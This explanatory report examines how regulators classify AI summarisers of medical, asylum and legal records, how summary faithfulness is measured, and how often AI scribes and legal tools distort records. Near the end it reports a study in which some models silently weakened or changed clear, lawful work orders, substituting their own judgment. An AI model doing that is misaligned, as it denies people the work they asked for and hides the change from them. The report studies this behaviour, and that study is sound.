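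The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these rules. The most relevant exemption for summaries covers a "preparatory task", meaning work that comes before the assessment and has very little effect on it. The Act's examples are indexing, searching, processing and linking. A tool that points an official to the relevant legal provisions may qualify, but one that recommends an outcome or evaluates the individual case does not.

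The Commission gives human review much less weight than the MHRA does. A supplier cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to check the output, because people are supposed to oversee high-risk systems anyway. Human review matters only as evidence that the tool's task is limited. The European exemption therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that summarising has little influence on the decision.

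On page 128, the Commission applies the exemption to tools that transcribe asylum interviews, translate the transcripts or produce "neutral summaries" for the file. A system loses the exemption if it does more than this, for example by assessing credibility, connecting the applicant's statements to the law or adding elements that the statements did not contain. The Act does not bind the British Home Office, but its interview summariser is the kind of tool the Commission describes.

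#### Additions that nobody intended

The draft does not settle whether a summariser keeps its exemption if it adds such elements by mistake. The case for keeping it depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Commission equates with the purpose its supplier has defined. The supplier makes the assessment before putting the system on the market. No supplier intends its tool to invent testimony, so a tool that adds a false detail to one summary in fifty could still be "intended" to produce neutral summaries.

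The case against this view relies on the wording of the Commission's example, which describes what the system does and omits what its supplier intended. The Commission also wants officials and companies to read the exemptions narrowly, and in light of the Act's condition that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome. If a summary states that police officers followed the applicant, when she never claimed to know who followed her, the official may well decide differently.

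Intended purpose seems likely to decide whether the exemption applies. If a single mistaken addition ended the exemption, hardly any generative summariser could qualify, and the Commission evidently expects some to. A supplier whose own tests showed frequent additions would find it hard to defend describing its summariser as "neutral". But the draft does not require such tests or specify how many additions are too many.

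Suppliers also assess themselves. Before selling an exempt tool, a supplier has to describe the tool's purpose, explain why it would otherwise be high-risk, identify the exemption that applies and explain why the tool does not profile people. The supplier must keep this assessment ready for the authorities and enter the tool in an EU database. The Commission's list of contents for the assessment does not include an error rate. Authorities can investigate later, order a supplier to comply and fine one that misclassified its tool to get around the rules. It would be hard to accuse a supplier of deliberate misclassification if it honestly meant to sell a neutral summariser but sold an inaccurate one.

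#### What "neutral" means

All the Commission's examples of going beyond a neutral summary involve adding something. The summary that reads "She did not report it" adds nothing but omits the brother's arrest, and the draft does not settle whether an omission can make a summary less than neutral.

Nearby examples suggest a stricter meaning. The Commission's next example after the summariser is a tool that extracts location data from an applicant's phone. Its output is neutral because it provides every piece of data without preferring any. A tool that organises a case file keeps its exemption only if it omits nothing and does not rank documents by importance. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" is a value judgment and goes beyond a narrow procedural task.

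No summary could meet those standards. To shorten a 50-page transcript to one page, a model has to keep some statements and omit most, which amounts to sorting an applicant's testimony into useful and less useful parts. The official can see a document labelled "less useful" and open it anyway, but she can't tell from a summary that a sentence is missing.

The Commission withdraws exemptions from parts of a larger AI system when the combined output materially influences a decision. A summariser that feeds a credibility-scoring tool would therefore probably lose its exemption. The same summariser could keep it if a human official read the summary and assessed credibility herself, although a distortion in the summary could mislead her just as badly.

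### Summaries for judges

The Commission is more cautious about summaries in its chapter on courts. It separates retrieval from interpretation but is inconsistent about tools that fall between the two.

| Task | Position in the Commission's draft |
|---|---|
| Transcribe a court hearing | Not high-risk |
| Find where a topic came up in the transcript | Not high-risk |
| Build a timeline of events from the evidence | Not high-risk |
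| Turn a judgment into a plain-language summary for the public | Not high-risk |
| Summarise published decisions in a public database | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Summarise a hearing or select its key arguments | Possibly high-risk |
| Identify the relevant legal points in retrieved sources and summarise them | Probably high-risk |
| Summarise an asylum interview neutrally | Exempt as a preparatory task |

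The European Commission describes transcription as "largely clerical and technical", but concedes that errors in a transcript may affect people's fundamental rights. It reasons that this risk does not change the tool's purpose, which is to record what people said. The MHRA reasons the same way about scribes.

The Commission thinks the answer could be different once a tool summarises the transcript or picks out the main arguments. This is hard to reconcile with the asylum example, because an interview transcript and a hearing transcript can contain much the same testimony. The Commission might reply that picking out arguments for a judge involves more evaluation than a neutral summary does. But summarising an interview also involves choosing which of the applicant's reasons to include, and her claim may depend on that choice.

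The timeline tool is another doubtful case. The Commission describes it as organising evidence without analysing it, but it reconstructs the order of events from several documents. When two documents give different dates for an event, someone or something has to choose one, and a reader may infer from the resulting order that one event caused another.

The exemption for case-law databases is easier to defend, because judges can open the full decision, as the lawyers in *Detroit Timber* could. This part of the Act does not cover tools that lawyers use to prepare their own filings, because lawyers do not act on a judge's behalf.

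None of this is final. *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, says that the consultation ran until 23 June 2026 and that the Commission set no formal date for adoption but planned to finish before the high-risk rules took effect. At the end of July, Mayer Brown (2026) still described the classification guidelines as a draft, although the Commission had by then adopted separate guidelines on transparency. It appears that no final version had been published by late November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that the Commission was consulting on a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must make.

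The Commission has time to revise the text. The rules for the listed high-risk uses begin to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

### Decision support in the United States

In 2016, Congress excluded some software that supports doctors' decisions from the medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, the FDA calls this software "non-device" decision support. The agency revised its guidance on the exclusion on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on 29 January.

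The revision was part of a push for lighter rules. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote the FDA's commissioner as wanting to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. They found it unusual that the FDA made such substantial changes without asking for public comment. The guidance mentions AI only in passing, as one method that a supplier might describe to users, and does not discuss AI scribes.

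Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Its maker must not intend it to analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor. It must work with medical information, such as test results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's decision without dictating it. And it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

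The FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries", such as discharge papers, among the functions that meet the third criterion. In one radiology example, a program drafts a summary of a radiologist's written findings for the patient's report, including a diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this program as long as a professional reviews and finalises the draft. If the program also analyses the scan, it is a device.

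This view treats the scan as the risky input and the radiologist's words as a safe one. But a model can drop a doubt the radiologist expressed without ever seeing the scan, as models often did in the tests by Belem and colleagues. The radiologist who wrote the findings could catch the change fairly easily because she knows what she meant, but a doctor elsewhere who receives only the summary could not.

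The requirement of independent review is the most promising part of the American approach. The FDA recommends that suppliers identify the information their software uses, describe how they tested it and alert users to missing data. Recommendations should rest on inputs "that do not omit material information". Software for urgent decisions fails the requirement, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation and automation bias grows under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not clarified which decisions count as time-critical. A summary of a patient's history might inform a time-critical decision in an emergency department but not in an outpatient clinic.

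The basis for a summary is the record itself, so if the FDA applied its criterion strictly, a summariser would have to let the doctor trace each statement to the passage behind it. But the guidance concentrates on the evidence and logic behind treatment recommendations, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines, and contains no such rule for summaries. The warning about omissions also covers what goes into a recommendation, not what a summary leaves out. The guidance is also advisory, and suppliers may satisfy the statute in other ways.

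### Purpose without a standard of faithfulness

The MHRA, the Commission and the FDA all start with what a supplier intends its product to do, but none relies on the supplier's description alone. The MHRA disregards disclaimers that conflict with a company's advertising, the Commission looks at how parts of a system work together, and the FDA considers what kind of data the software analyses. Even so, a summariser that stays within its declared purpose can remain exempt under all three sets of rules, however often it distorts a record.

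The three documents address errors. The MHRA wants makers to reduce hallucination through design, the Commission rules out added elements, and the FDA asks for a description of test results. None of the documents sets a maximum error rate for exempt summarisers, a minimum share of material facts a summary must keep, or a test suppliers must pass. Other rules, including data protection law and hospitals' own safety procedures, may still apply to these tools.

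Regulators have a reasonable excuse for not setting a required level of faithfulness. Even for high-risk systems, the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without specifying a number. A figure for faithfulness would mean little unless regulators and suppliers agreed on how to measure it, including how to count an omitted reason or "might".

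## How researchers measure whether a summary is faithful

Holding a signer, a deployer or a supplier to a standard of faithfulness requires a way to measure it. If a hospital wrote an accuracy target into its contract for an AI scribe, for example, it would need a way to tell whether the supplier had met it. The supplier would want to know that another tester would get much the same figure.

The obvious method is to have a person compare each summary with its record. This is slow and expensive, so researchers have spent more than 20 years trying to automate it.

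### Word overlap

The best-known automatic measure is ROUGE, which dates from 2004. A person writes a reference summary of the document, and a program counts how many words, or short runs of words, from that summary also appear in the machine's summary.

Suppose the reference for the invented asylum interview is "Two men followed her home on 3 March. She did not report it," and the AI system writes "Two police officers followed her home on 3 March. She did not report it." The AI system's version contains 12 of the reference's 13 words and scores 92%. An accurate paraphrase, "On 3 March a pair of men trailed the applicant to her house, and she made no report," contains only seven of the words and scores 54%.

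ROUGE gives a higher score to the distorted version because it does not use the record. As Katwe and colleagues explain, a summary can match the reference closely and still contain details that the source lacks. Maynez and colleagues had already found in 2020 that ROUGE scores did not track faithfulness. BERTScore, a later measure, compares meanings and so can score "trailed" as close to "followed", but it too compares the summary with a reference rather than the record.

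The reference may also be wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 reference notes from two public collections of medical consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript, and the two collections averaged about 7 and 11 per note. One note turned "I think you've got a little contusion" into a definite diagnosis. An AI scribe that kept the doctor's "I think" would lose marks when scored against that note.

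### Entailment models

An entailment model estimates whether one text implies another, so it can compare a summary directly with its source. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, used one to score 1,800 summaries of clinical trials. For each sentence of a summary, the model calculated the probability that the trial record implied it. The summary's score was the share of its sentences with a probability above 0.5.

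On the invented summary, a perfect entailment model would pass "She did not report it" and fail the sentence about the police officers, so the summary would score 50%. The failed sentence also contains a correct date, but the method passes or fails each sentence as a whole. It cannot detect that the summary omits the reason, because it tests only the sentences in the summary.

Entailment models have trouble with paraphrase. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a small one caught 93% of the errors in text that stayed close to its source. On news summaries that reworded their sources, its accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a related weakness in automatic measures. Their scores changed when summaries were reworded in seven ways meant to preserve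 the meaning, such as simplifying the vocabulary, mainly because the measures were sensitive to wording and structure.

A small average improvement can also look more important than it is. When Williams added relevant medical literature to the prompts, the average score rose by 0.013, or about one more supported sentence in 77. The rise was statistically significant because there were so many summaries, but a reader would be unlikely to notice it. Only one person checked outputs by hand, and only 51 of them, so it is uncertain how closely the scores match human judgment.

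### Questions and answers

Another method, developed around 2020, generates questions from the summary and answers each one twice, first using only the summary and then using only the record. Different answers suggest a distortion. For "Who followed her home?", the answer from the summary is "two police officers" and the answer from the record is "two men".

Questions generated only from the summary will not reveal what it leaves out, so the software also has to generate some from the record, such as "Why did she not report it?" The record gives the brother's arrest as the reason, but the summary gives none. The result depends heavily on the choice of questions. If they covered only when the incident happened and whether she reported it, the software would find nothing wrong.

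### Counting claims

Many newer methods split a text into claims, the smallest statements that somebody can check as supported or unsupported. A person or a model then checks each claim against the other text. This gives two measures:

**Precision** = supported claims in the summary ÷ all claims in the summary

**Coverage** = record claims that the summary keeps ÷ all claims in the record

The invented summary makes four claims: two people followed the applicant home, it happened on 3 March, the people were police officers, and she did not report it. The record supports all of these except the claim about the police, so precision is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%.

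The record contains five claims.

| Claim in the record | Does the summary keep it? |
|---|---|
| Two men followed her home. | Yes |
| It happened on 3 March. | Yes |
| She thought they might be police. | No, it states this as fact |
| She did not report it. | Yes |
| Her reason was her brother's arrest after he complained. | No |

Coverage is therefore 3 ÷ 5, or 60%.

Precision does not measure omissions, such as the missing reason. If somebody corrects the first sentence to "Two men who might have been police followed her home on 3 March" and leaves the second alone, precision rises to 100%, although the official still cannot tell why she kept silent. Coverage is now 80% because the summary still omits that reason.

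Low coverage is not necessarily a fault. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) used a language model to score 103 summaries, some of which got low marks for completeness. The researchers read those summaries and found that they had lost marks mainly for a trivial reason, not repeating the patient's name after the first sentence.

Both figures also depend on how finely the evaluator splits the text into claims. The last claim in the table could be split into three: her brother complained, officers arrested him, and that was why she did not report the men. Coverage would then fall from 60% to 43% without any change to the summary. Two suppliers' figures are comparable only if both used the same rules for splitting.

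Splitting a summary into claims can also hide an error in the link between two of them. If a summary puts the applicant's passport application after the incident instead of before it, a checker that tests each event separately will find support for both. To catch the error, it has to test the order of events as a separate claim.

According to Liu and colleagues, automatic methods are still unreliable at detecting reordered events, reversed causes and changed quantities, while existing tools catch swapped names and reversed negatives more easily. This is their reading of the field in June 2026, not a result of their own experiments. The work on cancer patients gives it some support, since wrong dates and sequences were among the main factual errors its researchers found by hand.

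### Weighting errors by severity

Precision and coverage don't show which error could decide the case. Another summary with the same 75% precision and 60% coverage might read, "Two men who might have been police followed her home on 4 March. She did not report it." This version preserves her doubt but gets the date wrong by a day. The wrong date could matter if she gave the right one at a later hearing, but the earlier summary's false certainty about the police seems more likely to affect the decision.

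One remedy is to give important claims more weight. Suppose claims that could decide the case count three times as much as the others. The incident itself, her doubt about who the men were and her reason for not reporting them each get a weight of 3. The date and the failure to report each get a weight of 1.

| Measure | Summary that says the men were police | Summary with the wrong date |
|---|---|---|
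| Precision | 75% | 75% |
| Coverage | 60% | 60% |
| Weighted precision | 63% | 88% |
| Weighted coverage | 45% | 64% |

The weights separate the two summaries, but in a long summary hundreds of correct claims could still outweigh one severe error unless the score is capped. *PsyInterviewee* (2026), a paper on simulated mental-health interviews, starts from a score of 5 and deducts 0.8 for a minor error, 1.8 for a material one and 3.0 for a severe one. Any severe error limits the score to 2, however much else is right. If the false certainty about the police counts as severe and the wrong date as minor, the two summaries score 2 and 4.2. The scheme does not count an omission as a false claim, so the missing reason would need a separate rule.

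Someone still has to decide which errors are severe. *ReEvalMed* (2025) notes that an error about the location of a problem can change an operation, whereas failing to mention food in the oesophagus has little clinical impact. When Fox and colleagues asked two language models to grade the importance of medical details without guidance, the models agreed barely more than chance would predict, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written grading guide, the score was 0.66, though the researchers had also changed the set of details and at least one of the models. Two clinicians, one of them an author of the work, later applied the guide to 32 findings. Their grades matched the existing ones in 25 cases and never differed by more than one grade.

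Clinicians can therefore grade severity fairly consistently if they have written rules. Asylum officials would need different rules, and the right grade might vary from one file to the next.

### Language models as judges

The most flexible automatic method is to give a second language model the record, the summary and a set of criteria, and have it return a verdict or a score. Researchers call this model a judge. It can handle paraphrase better than a small entailment model, and it is cheap enough to run on every summary an organisation produces.

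A judge needs to see the record to assess whether a summary is faithful to it. In an example from Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho, a system answered that it could not determine the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer passed it three times. When the judge also had the source passages, its output cited the price range per square foot that they gave.

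Across a larger set of tests, three judges were 57% to 59% accurate without the source and 78% to 80% accurate with it. Accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flagged and the share of sound items it passed, so guessing would score 50%. The source made more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive model cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. A supplier without access to a customer's files therefore cannot make up for that by buying a better judge.

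Even when they have the source, AI judges can rate summaries far too generously. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, December 2025) compared G-Eval, a judging method that uses a GPT model, with two PhD students. Both rated summaries from five systems for faithfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. G-Eval's averages ranged from 4.96 to 4.99, and the students' from 3.98 to 4.42.

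G-Eval and the students also disagreed about which summaries were better. G-Eval scored a method that extracts key sentences and then rewrites them slightly higher than GPT-5 (4.99 to 4.96), while the students scored it lower (3.98 to 4.42). Two students are a small panel, and models from the GPT family wrote all the summaries, so G-Eval's high scores could be partly due to a bias toward familiar writing. Even so, a measure that gives everything nearly full marks cannot support a minimum standard.

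AI judges seem more dependable for broad comparisons. Liu and colleagues had five models rank human and AI summaries, and excluded each model's rankings of its own work. The models ranked the human summary above a given model's summary in 70% to 95% of cases, close to the 66% to 90% among human readers.

#### Omissions

Judges are much worse at noticing omissions than added or altered content. Fox, who works at Composo, a company that runs such evaluations, and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for a single error planted in one note of each pair. Across eight judge designs, the judge scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%.

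The researchers think omissions are hard to detect because they leave no text for the judge to examine. Telling the judge to look for missing information made it flag more notes without making it much more accurate. Two designs that included this instruction and asked for a yes-or-no answer flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones.

Breaking the task into claims helped. The software first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether the note contained each one, which is close to measuring coverage. One version flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 3% of the clean ones. Another, which did everything in a single prompt, flagged 37% and 6%, so it still missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions.

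#### An unchosen severity scale

Judge models also penalise some kinds of error more than others, in effect applying a severity scale that nobody has agreed on. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, planted errors in news summaries and examined how two small judge models arrived at their ratings out of 5. One of them, Themis, typically gave a 2 for a swapped name or a reversed meaning, but a 3 for a wrong number or date, the same as for a spelling mistake. An asylum official would not treat a wrong date and a misspelling as equally serious. Larger models may behave differently, but anyone relying on their scores would need to check whether they do.

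### How consistent human ratings are

Researchers usually test an automatic measure by comparing it with human ratings, but people do not apply a strict standard consistently either. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) changed words in radiology reports, for instance from "mild" to "severe", and tested whether summaries for patients reflected the changes. GPT-5 judged the summaries, and two trainee radiologists rated 105 of them by the same criteria.

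GPT-5's judgments agreed with those of two trainee radiologists at 0.55 and 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the trainees agreed with each other at 0.53. GPT-5 was about as good a judge as a second trainee, but mainly because the trainees disagreed so often. The trainees agreed least, at 0.46, on whether a summary had added something unsupported, although they had a written definition.

Paschali and colleagues scored certainty separately from other facts, and the radiologists' agreement on it was only 0.50. So two trained readers may well differ on how to mark an omission like the missing "might be" in the asylum summary.

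Human ratings also tend to be lenient about single errors. Under the strict definition most researchers use, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias* (August 2026), Zhang, Feng and Zhou investigated whether raters follow that rule. They had five language models check every sentence in four collections of summaries, each of which people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful as a whole. They then tested whether the average of the sentence verdicts or the worst one matched the human labels better.

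The average matched better for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two. Many raters had apparently passed summaries that were mostly right. The models could have been wrong instead, so the researchers looked at summaries that people had called faithful but in which every model had flagged a sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the "faithful" summaries, depending on the collection. A person then checked 78 of the sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The sample is small, but the result is hard to explain if the raters were applying the strict rule.

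The invented asylum summary fails under that rule because one of its claims is false. A rater judging by overall impression might pass it because most of it is right.

The leniency carries over into automatic measures that researchers fit to human ratings. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, combined several measures, using human ratings to decide how much each should count. The combination matched the ratings better than the individual measures did. For summaries, however, the raters scored each point separately and the researchers averaged the scores, so the combined measure was fitted to penalize one serious error in a long summary only lightly.

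### What a regulator or court could rely on

A court can decide whether a single disputed sentence is a distortion by comparing it with the transcript, much as the Munich judges compared Google's overviews with the pages they cited. It doesn't need a score to do this. But the comparison works only if the deployer has kept the record and somebody knows which sentence to dispute.

An automatic check can help find summaries that need another look, but a clean result is a poor reason to skip review. Suppose a fifth of a clinic's notes omit an important fact, and the clinic uses the version of Fox and colleagues' method that flagged 25% of notes with omissions and 3% of notes without them. Out of 1,000 notes, it would flag about 71, of which about 49 would have an omission. About 151 of the 929 notes it passed would also have one. A clean result would lower the chance of an omission only from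 20% to 16%, so a supplier could hardly use it to prove that a note was complete.

Even those rates may not hold elsewhere. When Fox and colleagues tried their methods on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes, none of the cut-off scores they had set on their own test notes transferred. A regulator would have to set a pass mark using records like those the tool will handle, rather than copy one from a published test.

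Comparisons between tools are more reliable than absolute scores if testers use the same records, claim-splitting rules and severity guide for each tool. People also need to check a sample of the AI judge's verdicts claim by claim, since the judge may give higher scores to summaries by its own family of models.

A single percentage from a supplier means little without those details. "98% faithful" could mean an average score of 4.9 out of 5 from a model judge, which Yuan and Zhang's results suggest is easy to get. It could also mean that the record supports 98% of claims. In that case, if a typical summary contains 20 claims and errors fall at random, about a third of summaries would contain at least one unsupported claim. The figure would also not count omissions.

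## How often AI systems alter medical, legal and other trusted records

Published error rates for AI-written medical notes range from about 1.5% to 97%. The low figure is the share of sentences that contain an error, while the high figure is the share of notes that do. The two figures also use different definitions of an error.

Measured error rates also depend on when the test was done. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. In 2023, for example, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation. An error rate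 from 2024 may therefore be far too high for a new product but still about right for an organisation that runs an old model, as the Home Office does with GPT-4o.

### From faulty sentences to faulty notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest sentence-by-sentence check of AI-written clinical notes. Fifty doctors compared 12,999 sentences drafted by GPT-4, a 2023 model, with transcripts of the consultations. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found hallucinations in 1.47% of the note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of the transcript sentences, and points out that the study has ties to a company that sells AI scribes. According to Williams, the doctors rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment.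 A transcript is usually much longer than the note, so comparing the two percentages understates how far omissions outnumbered hallucinations.

A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but a doctor signs whole notes. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, and errors are independent, the chance that a 20-sentence note contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^20 ≈ 0.26, or 26%

Counting only the major hallucinations, the same calculation gives about 12%.

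The 26% figure assumes that an error in one sentence makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, which is doubtful. If a scribe gets a drug's name wrong, the wrong drug can appear in the history, the medication list and the plan. Background noise can cause errors in half of one note and none in the next patient's. When errors cluster like this, the same number of errors affects fewer notes. At an error rate of 1.47% per sentence, a thousand 20-sentence notes would contain about 294 faulty sentences, so at most 29% of the notes could be affected. If each affected note had three faulty sentences, only about 10% of the notes would contain errors. The 26% figure is therefore close to the maximum for that error rate, although it leaves out omissions.

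### Three commercial scribes in the summer of 2026

Fox and colleagues measured whole notes from products on sale in 2026. They ran 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes and collected 565 notes, most in August and the rest in June. About 100 of the consultations came from existing British and American research collections, and the researchers wrote the other 40.

Claude Opus 5 searched the notes and flagged 5,898 possible errors as important enough to examine. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each one, and GPT-5.4 settled disagreements. The 618 findings that remained came from 177 notes, or 31% of the total. The shares of notes with remaining findings for the three products were 21%, 40% and 42%. The product with the lowest share had received written transcripts instead of audio, so the gap may be partly due to speech recognition errors in the other two.

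Many of the surviving errors could affect treatment. One note gave half the paracetamol dose the doctor specified. Another recorded a grandmother's cancer as the mother's. Notes also recorded an ECG as performed that day when the patient still had to arrange it, and turned a choice between two antibiotics into prescriptions for both. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the scribes also documented physical examinations in telephone consultations, where none could have taken place.

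Some errors were partly due to the test conditions. The scribes had no access to patient records and invented missing names, sexes and dates that a hospital's system would often have supplied. Without those errors, the share of faulty notes falls to 25%.

A rough check of the results also shows that errors cluster in some notes, so assuming they are independent overstates how many notes are affected. Several searches could find the same error, and by one count the 618 findings amount to about 265 distinct errors. If these were scattered at random, they would have affected about 37% of the notes, but only 31% were affected. Another way of grouping the findings gives between 352 and 529 distinct errors, which would mean stronger clustering.

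The researchers had a model review a sample of 115 notes under four standards, and the share of notes found faulty depended heavily on which standard they told it to apply.

| Review standard | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|
| Opus 5, told to reject a proposed error if it defensibly could | 28% |
| GPT-5.5, with the same instruction | 55% |
| Both models, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | 28% |
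| Opus 5, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 97% |

A supplier could quote 28% and a critic 97% for the same notes. The strict figure of 28% is probably the better guide to errors that could hurt someone. Under a written guide to severity, 476 of the 617 graded findings in the full study could plausibly have changed a patient's care or safety. But the strict figure may be too low. A doctor among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 findings in a random sample, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another. They also accepted all 13 errors that the models had rejected and the researchers had mixed into the samples. Either the models had rejected genuine errors, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible mistake.

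Under the strict standard, the reviewing models upheld 32% of the proposed errors in doses and measurements but only 6% of the proposed omissions, because whether a missing fact belonged in the note is a matter of judgment. Omissions made up 23% of the final list of errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. The results are closer when counted by note. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15% of notes, and doctors who reviewed 356 of their own AI drafts in an earlier pilot reported them in 18%.

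### Ontario's tests of 20 scribes

The government of Ontario tested AI scribes before recommending them to doctors. Its purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, sent the same two simulated recordings to every bidder. Medical professionals from two public health bodies then judged whether the resulting notes were accurate and complete. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviews the professionals' comments on the 20 approved suppliers.

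Every approved supplier's notes contained errors. Nine of the 20 scribes produced notes with fabricated details, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or a finding of "no masses". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, including six that missed them in both.

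These are counts of suppliers, not notes. The nine scribes that made things up did so in 9 to 18 of the 40 notes (23% to 45%). The mental health figures are more precise and imply faults in 23 notes (58%). Because there were only two recordings, one badly pronounced drug name could account for most of the twelve drug errors. On the other hand, the suppliers produced the notes in private. They had to attest that they had not edited them, but nobody could tell whether a supplier had run a recording several times and sent in the best result.

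The tests are also fairly old. The Auditor General dates the purchasing arrangement to April 2025, while Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that the 20 scribes were recommended in 2024. The results are therefore better evidence of how Ontario chose its scribes than of how well current scribes perform.

Accuracy hardly affected which suppliers were approved. It was worth 20 of the 530 points available, or 4%, while a supplier's presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. Suppliers needed 371 points overall, with no minimum score for accuracy. Those approved averaged 405 points, including 12 for accuracy, so a typical one could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed with 393.

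The Auditor General recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting a minimum score. Supply Ontario accepted the minimum but rejected the extra weight because it considered the balance appropriate given its mandatory requirements. However, suppliers only had to declare at the mandatory stage that they met those requirements. Doctors using the scribes also did not have to confirm in the software that they had checked a note. Supply Ontario agreed to look into requiring that confirmation in future purchases.

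The Auditor General of Ontario cited England's health service as a better example because it told hospitals to use only AI scribes registered as Class I medical devices. New British guidance undercut that rule two months later.

### The London patient recorded as diabetic

In London in 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and looked through his records with him. In *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, Nolan (2025) traces the diagnosis to a summary labelled as the work of Annie, an Anima Health tool with Class I registration.

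The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis around that time. The summary omitted this and instead described chest pain and shortness of breath, probably due to heart disease, along with type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs and doses. It gave the letter's source as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the health service, called it "a one-off case of human error". He said an employee at the man's general practice had noticed and corrected the mistake, but got distracted and saved the original version. Another health service employee told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Anima did not answer Nolan's questions.

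The two accounts are compatible. Noble explains how the false summary got into the file, but not why the tool produced it. The address looks like placeholder text from a sample letter, so the tool may have been using a source other than the hospital's letter, but nobody has publicly confirmed this. The practice had a duty to save the corrected version, and only the supplier could find out where the mention of diabetes came from.

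*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports a case from August 2026 in which a patient who had agreed to AI transcription found a medical letter that falsely said she had taken psychedelic mushrooms. Cases like this don't show how common errors are, and they come to light because the errors are glaring. A patient is much less likely to notice that "possible angina" has become "angina".

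### Legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) reports a 2024 test of commercial legal tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which the companies had advertised as avoiding invented citations. The researchers put about 200 questions on US law to the tools and graded the answers themselves, counting an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about 17% of answers and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4 working without a legal database.

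Many of the faulty answers cited real cases but misdescribed them. Some stated the opposite of what the court decided, and others presented one side's argument as the court's own view. The tools also had to find the right cases before describing them, so the error rates include retrieval failures as well as distortions. A tool given the correct judgment and asked only to summarise it would probably have done better.

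The products have since changed, and there seems to be no comparable test of how often the tools on sale in late 2026 misdescribe a court decision. Rulings about errors in lawyers' filings cannot be used to calculate that rate.

Results for models released in autumn 2026 are available for a related task, following work orders. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful work orders, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and measured how often each model weakened or changed the instructions without flagging it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 43% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%, while the other 13 models averaged 6%. In legal work, the two Claude models averaged 71% and the rest averaged 20%.

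When AlShikh challenged 65 of the changes, the Claude models' replies in about three-quarters of cases included an acknowledgement that they had substituted their own judgment. The rates do not carry over to summaries, because substituting judgment differs from losing a detail by accident, and drafting a contract differs from summarising one. But a lawyer who asks for the agreed terms and receives softer ones has the same problem as a reader of a distorted summary, because the text looks finished and nothing in it indicates the change.

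### News and science

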